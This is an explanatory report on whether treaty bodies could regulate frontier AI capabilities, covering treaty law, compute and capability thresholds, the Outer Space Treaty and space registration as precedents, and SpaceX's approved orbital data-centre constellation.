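# International treaty bodies as a route to regulating AI capabilities

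## What treaty bodies do and what regulating AI capabilities would require

States have agreed treaties on outer space, nuclear material, civil aviation, telecommunications, weapons and greenhouse gases, all of which have dangers or benefits that cross borders. They have usually also set up a treaty body, an organisation or committee that a treaty or the United Nations (UN) creates to apply, monitor or develop the agreed rules. Proposals to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often use one of these bodies as a model. In 2023 both Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, UN University working paper).

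Most proposals to regulate AI capabilities by treaty concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By 6 December 2026, states had concluded no binding worldwide treaty limiting these models' capabilities. Older treaty regimes are the nearest thing to evidence on whether one could work.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may also be called a convention, a protocol or a statute. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. Much of it codifies older custom, according to LegaCarta's short legal summary, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Those customary rules apply even to states that never joined the convention.

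Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference takes a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. States usually sign next, and for most multilateral treaties signature is a statement of intent. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties, but it must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It becomes committed to the treaty by ratifying it, which means depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need, and it can last indefinitely because treaties generally set no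 deadline for ratifying. A state that did not sign can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes a single step.

A treaty may not be in force even after states have ratified it, because each treaty sets its own condition for taking effect. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six accessions, and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to choose a condition. If they required ratification by the United States and China, the treaty would bind the states that matter most once in force, but either state could keep it from taking effect. If they required only sixty ratifications from any states, the treaty could enter into force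 without any country that hosts a frontier developer.

States can also limit their treaty obligations. A state can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or modifies the effect of particular provisions for that state. By default, reservations are permitted unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with its object and purpose. The Criminal Court's statute and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change forbid all reservations. A state may withdraw on the terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the state needs the consent of all the parties, or it must give twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that never joins unless that state consents.

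Companies would not be parties to an AI treaty. The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, and a government would have to apply the treaty to developers through its own laws and regulators. If those laws fell short, the state would be responsible, because Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law as an excuse for breaching the treaty.

### Votes, consensus and the veto

Once a treaty is in force, its members still have to decide what a standard should contain, whether a national report is adequate, and what to do about a state in breach. Under their rules, UN committees decide by a majority of the members present and voting, with one vote each, but many avoid voting. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's trade-law commission, reported only one formal vote in its history, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. When its members could not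 agree on parts of a draft convention, they put the disputed provisions in square brackets and left them to a diplomatic conference.

Consensus in this sense is weaker than unanimity, because a text passes without a vote and states can go along with it while recording their reservations. Roughly 80 per cent of the resolutions of the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit, pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Consensus is useful there because Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and governments are more likely to carry out a text they have accepted. Some forums follow a stricter consensus rule, under which they adopt a decision only if no participating state formally objects, so a single government can block it. Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty this way at a conference in March 2013, according to DIPublico's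 *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, and days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3.

The Security Council is the only UN organ that can pass resolutions of this kind with binding force. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of its fifteen members and no negative vote from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. An abstention by one of these five does not block a decision. An AI agency that relied on the Council for enforcement would therefore have little recourse against the United States or China, the two countries with the leading AI developers.

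### The jobs a treaty body can do

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models according to what each institution would do.

| Model | Existing example | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An observatory that publishes an annual report on the state of AI |
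| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Meetings of the parties to the UN climate convention | A forum that drafts non-binding standards for national policymakers |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A body that certifies countries' oversight of AI, with trade barriers against uncertified ones |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | An authority that inspects systems, requires audits and restricts deployment |
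| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board that coordinates national regulators to keep AI from upsetting geopolitical stability |
| International joint research | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | One shared facility for advanced AI, with a moratorium on large training runs elsewhere |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A collaborative that buys or builds AI systems and spreads access to them |

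According to the review, most of the proposals are vague about the attributes such an institution would need. Joint research and benefit-sharing are relevant to limits mainly as inducements, since a state might accept restrictions in return for access. The other models involve six jobs, and a body may do one or several of them.

A treaty body can assess evidence. States usually give this work to an expert review body, a group of specialists who examine research or national reports and can seldom make binding decisions. Critics cited in the review doubt that AI is ready for such a body, because the climate panel followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments and outside researchers often cannot get the data they need to study digital technologies. A treaty body can also set standards, either binding or advisory. According to research by von Ingersleben that the review cites, technical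 experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, but governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical ones.

Keeping a register is a modest task that gives all parties access to the same facts. The secretariat of the convention on trade in endangered species keeps a database of national import and export reports. An AI register might list advanced chips, or it might be an audit register, which records who examined which model or developer, against what standard and with what result. Many disarmament treaties and some environmental ones also require states to report on their own conduct, and a committee or the other parties can then review the reports. In an inspection, the treaty body's own staff check on site. Verification covers all the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. The IAEA's form of verification, called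 safeguards, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

The sixth job is responding to violations, which treaties handle in very different ways. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, adopted a detailed non-compliance procedure in 1992, five years after the treaty itself. Under general treaty law, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other parties respond to a material breach by unanimously agreeing to suspend or end the treaty. It also lets any one of them suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. A breach of a cap on AI capabilities would probably meet that test, because if one state trained a model far beyond the cap, restraint by the others would lose much of its purpose. But Article 60 only releases the other parties from their obligations, so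 unless the drafters provided a better remedy, the lawful response to a violation would be to abandon the cap.

### Five routes from an existing treaty to AI

Suppose states want an existing regime to cover AI. The routes open to them differ mostly in whose consent they need.

The parties to a treaty can agree that it already applies to AI, without amending the text or ratifying anything. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpretation takes account of any later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. The parties as a whole must agree, and their interpretation must respect the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose. They can therefore apply a clause on objects in orbit to a data centre on a satellite, but they cannot apply a clause on fissile material to a computer chip.

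Every party to a treaty has the right to help negotiate changes to its text, but by default an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the rest remain bound by the old text. Some treaties instead let an amendment bind every party once it is in force. Under the default rule, a state with a large AI industry could stay in the original treaty without being bound by an amendment on AI.

A protocol is a further treaty that adds specific duties to an existing one. SPREP (2025), the Pacific regional environment programme, explains that an optional protocol is independent of its parent treaty and needs its own ratification. It therefore binds only the states that accept it. A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, as the UN climate convention did with the Kyoto Protocol. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons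 also uses protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them.

A resolution can widen a body's mandate without amending the treaty. The members adopt it under the body's own voting rules, and no parliament has to ratify it. As Hausenloy and Dennis point out, governments created the IPCC by resolution, through the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, without a treaty. A resolution can give a body new work, such as producing studies, issuing guidance or hosting negotiations, but it does not normally place new duties on states.

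The remaining route is to copy an earlier regime's design into a new treaty. This frees the drafters from the old text and membership, but the new treaty must go through adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force, and it then binds only the states that chose to join. *International AI Institutions* concentrates on new institutions because they might suit advanced AI better, but it warns that governments have lately tended to extend existing norms and adapt existing bodies, and that United States policy has moved towards non-binding agreements.

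### Uses, capabilities and what a rule could measure

A rule on uses governs what people do with a technology. It might forbid a state from letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, or require a hospital to test a diagnostic program. A rule on capabilities governs what a model can do, such as design a pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack, regardless of who holds it or what they intend.

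The argument for capability rules rests on how general AI models are. Hausenloy and Dennis argue that because one model serves many tasks, rules written sector by sector become a game of "whack-a-mole". A trained model can also be copied easily across borders, so supporters of capability rules favour acting before or during training. Critics in the Institute's review object to the whole approach. Kaushik and Korda liken indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself", and Howard argues that central control over frontier models would favour companies that are already powerful. Capabilities are also harder to assess than use. Courts and inspectors know how to examine conduct, but a capability has to be measured, and every available measure is a proxy.

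Training compute is the easiest measure to write into law because it can be counted. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a total, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which duties or limits apply to a training run. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, but the link is loose. Hausenloy and Dennis warned in 2023 that it could weaken as algorithms improved, citing testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that algorithmic efficiency was then roughly doubling every year. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to produce would take about an eighth as much three years later, so a model with that ability would fall below a threshold fixed at 10^26.

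Test results are a more direct measure of capability. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which duties or limits apply to a model, and evaluators check for it by giving the model tasks and scoring its performance. A test can reveal an ability, but it cannot prove that the model has no others. Months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, outside researchers showed that it could produce music by fine-tuning it on sounds converted into pictures. An evaluator working from a list of image hazards would have had no reason to test for music. Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent its creation, and in 2023 developers were running many of the tests on their own products.

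Hardware has a physical location, which makes it easier to track. Large models need highly specialised chips, and a few countries control the supply chain. Hausenloy and Dennis compare tracking these chips with tracking uranium. But a count of chips puts an upper limit on what someone could train, while giving little information about what they did train or how capable it is. Inspectors would need physical access to data centres, which governments may refuse. A finished model is a file, so its owner can move it to machines that inspectors don't know about.

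Hausenloy and Dennis wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, so their figures are out of date, but the gap between each measure and the ability behind it remains. A treaty could combine the measures, using compute or chips to determine who must report and test results to determine what follows. Someone would still have to set the thresholds and keep revising them, under one of the decision rules described above.

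### Whether an existing model can be copied

After examining four existing institutions, Hausenloy and Dennis concluded that states cannot simply "copy-paste" one of them to deal with frontier AI. IAEA-style inspection requires a standard to inspect against, and they found no consensus on one for AI. ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, which they considered too slow for a field in which a year-old model is out of date. CERN is a joint scientific venture and has never had a regulatory role. They thought the IPCC was the most promising first step, but it has no enforcement powers. They advised the UN to build norms and consensus first and leave technical regulation until it had the capacity.

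That conclusion is about whole institutions, and the same paper recommends drawing on the strengths of several of them. The conclusion does not establish which parts of each regime would still work for AI, or whether the governments that host frontier developers would consent to them.

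## The Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets the basic rules for what states may do in space, and 118 states are parties to it, according to Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union settled its terms during the Cold War, when each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Some advocates of international AI rules therefore cite it as evidence that rivals can agree on how to govern a new technology.

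### From Sputnik to the treaty

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to any point on Earth, so Americans could no longer count on the oceans to protect them. Less than six weeks later the UN General Assembly took the position that states should use outer space only for peaceful purposes (Masson-Zwaan 2023, *Widening the horizons of outer space law*, chapter written with Roberto Cassar).

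The superpowers agreed that the UN should deal with space but disagreed about how. The Soviet Union proposed a UN agency for space research, while the United States and nineteen other states proposed a temporary committee. Moscow dropped its proposal, but the two sides could not agree on which states should sit on the committee. In December 1958 the UN General Assembly created the committee on American terms, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, India and the United Arab Republic did not take part in its first round of work. A year later the Assembly made the committee permanent as the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS).

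COPUOS worked on principles before it attempted a treaty. In 1961 the Assembly endorsed two principles, that international law applies in outer space and that no state may appropriate it. In 1963 it unanimously adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles, a non-binding resolution that added seven more. The United States wanted to allow private companies in space and the Soviet Union did not. One of the new principles settled this dispute by allowing companies to operate there, provided that a state authorised and supervised them and bore international responsibility for what they did.

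The treaty took seven months to negotiate. In May 1966, soon after a Soviet probe landed on the Moon, the United States proposed a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet Union replied with a draft that covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, and the Soviet Union accepted American proposals for freedom of scientific investigation and open access to installations on the Moon.

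The talks then stalled over tracking stations. The Soviet Union insisted that every party give equal tracking facilities to all other parties engaged in space exploration, and few states outside the Soviet bloc would agree. In September the United States offered to discuss tracking from American territory directly with Soviet officials, and within two weeks the Soviet Union submitted a revised draft. Article X of the treaty leaves the conditions for observing another state's spacecraft to agreement between the states concerned (American Branch of the International Law Association, 2023). The negotiators reached full agreement on 8 December 1966, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, ten years after Sputnik.

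### What the treaty requires

Most of the treaty's articles make the 1963 declaration binding. Every state may explore and use outer space, and no state may claim any part of it as territory. Articles VI to VIII make states responsible for their companies' activities, for damage and for the objects they register. These rules already cover satellites that carry AI chips.

The main addition was Article IV, in which the parties undertake not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The article also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not ban conventional weapons or military satellites in orbit. Chatham House pointed out in *Create a Global Code of Conduct for Outer Space* (2019) that armed forces have used satellites from the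 beginning and now rely on them for communication, intelligence, imaging and targeting.

The ban also doesn't cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007, the United States could protest only that the test violated the treaty's "intent and spirit", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Outer Space Treaty*. Thirteen months later, the United States shot down one of its own failed satellites.

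Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult before going ahead with a planned activity if it has reason to believe the activity could harmfully interfere with another state's. An AI treaty could similarly require states to consult before a very large training run. But under Article IX, the state planning the activity judges for itself whether it must consult, and the states it consults have no veto.

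Under Article XI, states agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". It sets no format, deadline or penalty. In almost six decades, states have made just over sixty submissions that refer to the article, according to the International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026). They seldom report military missions, and they usually describe only the civilian side of dual-use missions. Governments developing AI for military use would have the same reasons not to report it.

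### Harding's argument

Verity Harding, for many years the head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, has argued that the Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for AI. Harding (2020) wrote in *Lessons from history* that many people in AI doubt that states could agree globally even on general principles, given the tension between the great powers. She replied that the superpowers concluded the space treaty "at a time at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world".

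Harding also defends the treaty's limited nature as "a feature and not a flaw". Because the negotiators did not try to predict every future problem, they had a basic framework in place before anyone walked on the Moon. She gives much of the credit to political leadership, especially President Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing, which pushed governments to make policy for a technology that barely existed. She concludes that people who want AI rules should study what motivates governments and use those motives to encourage cooperation.

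Harding admits that the treaty has aged badly in some respects. Its drafters did not foresee cheap launches or private space companies, and it offers little help with debris or with the military space forces that governments have since planned. She also warns against simply applying the lessons of the past to the present.

Her later book, *AI Needs You*, returns to the treaty and rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, according to its publisher, Princeton University Press. A review in the Morning Star describes how the book discusses the treaty alongside the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons. That campaign resembles the Outer Space Treaty more closely than a treaty on frontier models would, because the campaign and Article IV both concern particular weapons.

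### How far the precedent reaches

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty restricted how states could use rockets but did not limit what the rockets could do. Both superpowers went on building larger and more accurate ones, and the missiles that had made Sputnik so alarming remained legal. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a cap on the capabilities of a technology such as AI.

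The superpowers also did not yet depend on the orbital weapons they gave up, because each could already threaten the other with missiles based on Earth. They did have some interest in such weapons. *Unregistered Satellites*, McDowell's table of objects missing from the UN's register, includes two Soviet space weapons tests from 1966, the year of the negotiations.

Governments treated spy satellites differently from orbital bombs and protected them. *The exclusive making of space law* (Van Eijk, 2025) uses diplomatic archives to show that the US government feared for its satellite programme when the International Civil Aviation Organization became interested in space in 1956. American officials persuaded the organisation's president to take the subject off its agenda. Frontier AI resembles the spy satellites more than the orbital bombs, since companies and governments already rely on it. Zia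 Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation made a similar objection in a Quartz article on Harding's essay, noting that algorithms were already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s.

Few countries had ventured into space in 1967, as the Harvard Gazette notes in *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom* (2026). The leading AI developers are also concentrated in two countries, which partly supports Harding's comparison. But these developers are companies that own their models and run them on national territory. Nobody owned outer space, so the treaty's ban on appropriation took no one's property.

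The 1963 compromise on private companies is easier to transfer to AI. It lets companies operate but makes their governments responsible for what they do, and a treaty could set the same rule for AI developers. The Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025) proposes something similar for cyber operations.

Launches were also hard to hide, which helped each side follow what the other was doing, but observing a satellite from the ground does not show whether it contains a warhead. The treaty lets states visit each other's stations and vehicles only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and it has no specific measures for dealing with a violation. Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted without inspection, probably because states had little to gain by breaking it. A state that secretly exceeded a cap on AI capabilities could gain a great deal, so the cap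 would need verification.

### A register entry for a satellite and for a model

The UN has kept a register of space objects since 1962, at first under a General Assembly resolution. The Registration Convention made registration a treaty duty in 1976. It has 78 parties, forty fewer than the Outer Space Treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Registration Convention*. Each party must keep a national registry and send the UN information on every object in it "as soon as practicable". The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) maintains the central register, which is open to everyone.

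Article IV of the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* lists five pieces of information, the first three of which are the launching state, a designator or registration number, and the date and place of launch. The launching state can be the state that launches the object, the state that pays another to launch it, or the state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. If several states qualify, they must decide together which of them will register the object.

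The fourth item is the object's orbit, described by four numbers. The nodal period is the time the object takes to circle the Earth once, and the inclination is the angle between its orbit and the equator. The apogee and perigee are its greatest and least heights above the Earth. The last item is the object's general function.

The table below shows a real entry for a satellite in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, beside an equivalent entry for Tern-3, an invented frontier model that an American company trained in a Norwegian data centre. The satellite's entry comes from a list that the United States sent to the UN in 2025, which the UN published as *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025).

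| Article IV field | Starlink-33932 | Tern-3 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Launching state | United States | United States or Norway, by agreement between them |
| Designator | 2025-091A | 2026-014A |
| Date and place | 2 May 2025, US Air Force Eastern Test Range | Training completed 9 March 2026, Norway |
| Orbit | Period 94.26 minutes; inclination 43 degrees; apogee 483 km; perigee 482 km | No equivalent; nearest substitute is training compute, 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
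| General function | C: practical uses such as weather or communications | General-purpose model for text, images and code |

A space launch has a known date, but the date to record for an AI model is a choice. The example uses the end of training because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an entry dated from public release would leave out that period.

Other governments would learn from the Tern-3 entry that the model exists, which state is responsible for it and roughly how much computing went into it. This information would be useful after an accident. Recording it would also be close to the space register's present purpose, which UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* describes as identifying the states responsible and liable for space objects.

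Tern-3's registration would reveal very little about its capabilities. The description of its function would fit almost any frontier model, whether or not the model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The compute figure is only a rough guide to capability, and the developer could give the model new abilities by training it further after registration.

Satellite entries have the same weakness. The United States uses the letter C for Starlink satellites and for three objects that it identifies only as USA 546, USA 547 and USA 548. The convention lets a state add more information, and a similar clause for AI could cover test results. To make those results compulsory, states would need something closer to an audit register.

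### Why outsiders can check one entry and not the other

People other than a satellite's operator can measure its orbit. The public catalogue at space-track.org tracks about 45,000 objects, and independent observers sometimes find mistakes in it. In *Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* (2024), radio astronomers reported a signal that seemed to come from a spent rocket stage, which should have been silent. Information from an amateur satellite-watching page indicated that the source was probably a satellite called OXP-1. The astronomers also recorded at least ten passes by objects that matched nothing in the catalogue.

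Under Article VI of the convention, if a state cannot identify an object that has damaged its property or may be hazardous, states with tracking facilities must help identify it as far as they feasibly can. Observers can also check whether operators follow rules. *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (Rayworth, Vida and colleagues, 2026) reported that large satellite networks are systematically brighter than the limits set by the International Astronomical Union. Observers detected this non-compliance, but that did not make the operators comply.

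A model is a file on a company's servers. Outsiders can test a released model's answers, but they cannot measure how much computing went into training it or confirm that it is the version in the register. They may not know that an unreleased model exists. They can see a data centre from outside, but not which models are running there. The Norwegian government could inspect the site where Tern-3 was trained, but other states would have to rely on what Norway or the United States told them unless the treaty gave them a right to inspect it too.

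### Late and missing registrations

States have registered most of what they launch, but the share appears to be falling. In *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, McDowell counted 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016, of which states had registered 93.8 per cent. In 2023 UNOOSA counted almost 17,000 satellites launched and 15,550 registered, or a little over 90 per cent. Its current figure, which also covers probes, landers and crewed spacecraft, is about 85 per cent. The three counts use somewhat different categories, and registration is still pending for some recent launches.

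The number of launches has grown very quickly. UNOOSA reports that states registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"* reports that operators launched 4,737 in the twelve months covered by a 2026 industry survey. The periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that registration is not keeping up. Nearly two-thirds of all active satellites belong to Starlink, so the register's completeness now depends heavily on how the United States reports Starlink launches.

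Registration can be slow even when a state complies. The satellite Starlink-33932 went into orbit on 2 May 2025. The United States sent its details to the UN on 29 September, and UNOOSA entered them in the register on 3 October. The UN document containing them is dated 23 December, but UNOOSA still listed it among 24 submissions in process on 23 February 2026. The same batch included USA 546, 547 and 548, which had been in orbit since November 2022. With a similar delay in AI, a developer could replace a model before other governments read about it.

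Few of the missing entries look like attempts at secrecy. McDowell classes only 20 of the 469 unregistered payloads as probable deliberate omissions, and suggests that most of the rest come from administrative oversight or confusion over which state should register a satellite. *Complications* describes communications satellites that neither the Netherlands nor the United Kingdom would register. France also left them out of its filings, although they had flown on Ariane, the rocket whose launches France registers. The United States and Norway could likewise leave Tern-3 unregistered, each expecting the other to register it.

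The low rate of deliberate omission from the satellite register is less encouraging for AI than it seems, because a government gains little by leaving off a satellite that other countries can see anyway. It could gain much more by leaving out an AI model that nobody else can detect.

### The Moon Agreement and the turn to voluntary rules

After 1967, COPUOS produced four more treaties, on the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage, registration and the Moon. The first three added detail to duties already in the Outer Space Treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It also committed its parties to set up an international regime for mining them once this was about to become feasible.

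The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications and entered into force in 1984, but fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The countries most likely to mine the Moon would have had to share control over an activity that might one day be valuable, and they could avoid this by staying out. A treaty that made AI developers share the benefits of frontier models would give their governments a similar reason not to join.

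The question the agreement tried to settle is still open. COPUOS has a working group on the legal aspects of space resources, while the United States has gathered support for the Artemis Accords, its own non-binding principles on lunar exploration. The International Institute of Space Law credits the Accords with encouraging states to use Article XI to share information about their lunar missions.

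COPUOS has not produced a treaty since 1979 and has instead turned to voluntary guidelines, on debris in 2007 and on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019. States could agree on these more easily because they create no new legal duties, but the results have been limited. *International Coordination and Support for SmallSat-enabled Space Weather Activities* (2020) observed that compliance with international guidelines on tracking and removing small satellites remained low.

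Six years later, *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) reported that operators were getting better at disposing of old rocket stages, but that too few satellites left crowded orbits at the end of their lives. The paper cites the European Space Agency's judgement that compliance is improving too slowly to stop the growth of debris. Voluntary rules have therefore changed some behaviour but have not kept pace with the number of launches, and AI companies are also expanding quickly.

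Ely Sandler argues in *Governing Outer Space* (2025) that cooperation has withered since the first space race while activity in orbit has outgrown the rules. The Harvard Gazette reports that he wants an annual conference on the Outer Space Treaty, similar to the yearly climate meetings, to update space law more regularly. Khan drew the same lesson for AI, telling Quartz that any first set of rules will contain mistakes or become outdated, so states also need a body that can adjust them.

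### Who made space law, and how COPUOS works now

Van Eijk disputes space lawyers' frequent description of the 1960s negotiations as unusually inclusive. They base it on COPUOS being the first permanent UN body to adopt consensus formally and on the treaty passing without opposition. But the committee had only 18 members at first, 24 from 1959 and 28 from 1961. It first expanded to make representation fairer in 1974, when three of the space treaties were complete and a fourth was nearly complete.

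Western governments said they had chosen members by "scientific capacity", which they sometimes defined as participation in the International Geophysical Year, a 1957–58 research programme. About 80 per cent of UN members had taken part, so that test could not have narrowed the list to 18. Van Eijk concludes that the real criteria were political loyalty and a racially biased judgement of which countries counted as scientific. From 1960 the US State Department told its delegates to "give a sense of meaningful participation" to countries that might otherwise become hostile.

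Van Eijk's finding weakens the treaty as a precedent, because consensus is easier to reach in a small committee whose members the great powers have picked. Van Eijk does not claim, however, that space law was more exclusive than other international law of the time. Working through the UN also allowed the United States to keep out the People's Republic of China, which had no seat there. An agreement on frontier AI would achieve much less without China.

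COPUOS now has 110 members and 62 permanent observers. The newest members are Côte d'Ivoire, the Gambia, Honduras, the Maldives, Malta and Zimbabwe, according to UNOOSA (2026). The full committee and its two subcommittees, one for scientific and technical questions and one for law, meet each year. Working groups prepare texts during and between sessions, and every decision still requires consensus.

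The larger membership makes the process fairer but slower, and money is also short. During the UN's cash crisis, COPUOS cut the 2026 meeting of its legal subcommittee to six working days and limited most statements to three minutes, according to UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026). If all 110 members spoke for three minutes on a single agenda item, their statements would take five and a half hours.

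A body that set compute or capability thresholds in this way would have to agree much faster than COPUOS usually does. The question of where outer space begins had been on the COPUOS agenda for sixty years when Brazil and Mexico held an event on it at the 2026 session, and states still have not agreed on an answer.

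## AI data centres in orbit, where space law already applies

Companies in the United States and China plan to run AI models on satellites. The Outer Space Treaty already covers such satellites, so the plans test how much of an AI system can fall under space law.

### The Starmind approval

The largest plan is Starmind, a constellation of up to one million computing satellites. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, applied for permission from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to commercial users. In its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX says the purpose is to meet "the surging demand for AI computing capacity".

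Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The satellites would fly between 500 and 1,002 km up, in orbits that keep their solar panels in almost constant sunlight. They would communicate mainly through laser links with SpaceX's Starlink network.

The FCC approved most of the plan on 25 November 2026, in the first US authorisation of its kind. It deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). SpaceX may use two radio bands, but only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, and it must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference.

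The order also sets four deadlines, listed in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). SpaceX must deploy one satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

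SpaceX must report to the FCC by 1 January and 1 July each year. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says the reports must include how many satellites the company has deployed, how many communicated with Earth during the period and how many it has taken out of operation. The FCC could use those figures to track the size of the fleet, but not to tell whether anyone had trained a frontier model on it.

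The deferred part concerns the disposal of satellites. Those in low orbit normally burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their working lives, but SpaceX wanted the option of moving its satellites above 600 km into a disposal orbit or an orbit around the Sun. The FCC thought the company had supplied too little information, according to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026). SpaceX must request a change to its licence before deploying any satellite that relies on those methods.

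Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, citing radio interference, debris, collisions and damage to astronomy. The FCC rejected their petitions. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a technical review that would also cover the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It would probably have said the same about objections to what AI models trained in orbit might be able to do.

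The FCC also left open whether the project can work. Computers produce a lot of heat, and in space a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The astrophysicist Adam Becker called a million such satellites "a fantasy" in an interview for *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). But even a small fraction of Starmind would raise the legal questions, and other companies have similar plans. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine, five of them American.

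### One model, three states

Suppose a company from state A trains a model called Tern-4 in orbit. It rents computing time on satellites that state B has registered and a company from B operates. People in state C then use the model. The example separates roles that one country may often combine. With Starmind, for instance, the United States would probably be both A and B.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty contains the 1963 compromise on private companies. It makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space" and leaves authorisation and supervision to the "appropriate" state. The treaty defines neither term. If A's company owned and ran the satellites, A would clearly be responsible for them. But a company that rents computing time only sends data and instructions from the ground, and A could argue that its company is no more active in space than someone calling on a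 satellite phone. The duty to supervise would then fall on B.

The treaty leaves B to decide what supervision involves. Without a new treaty, B could make reporting every training run above 10^26 FLOP a condition of the operator's licence. It could also choose to supervise only radio use and debris. The United States has been moving towards lighter supervision. Its July 2026 licensing rules require operators to share data on where their satellites are, but remove what the FCC (2026) calls "a large swath" of other rules. In the Starmind case the FCC went further and treated licensed space operations as extraterritorial, so they did not trigger its duties under the main US environmental law. Article VI still makes the United States responsible for Starmind.

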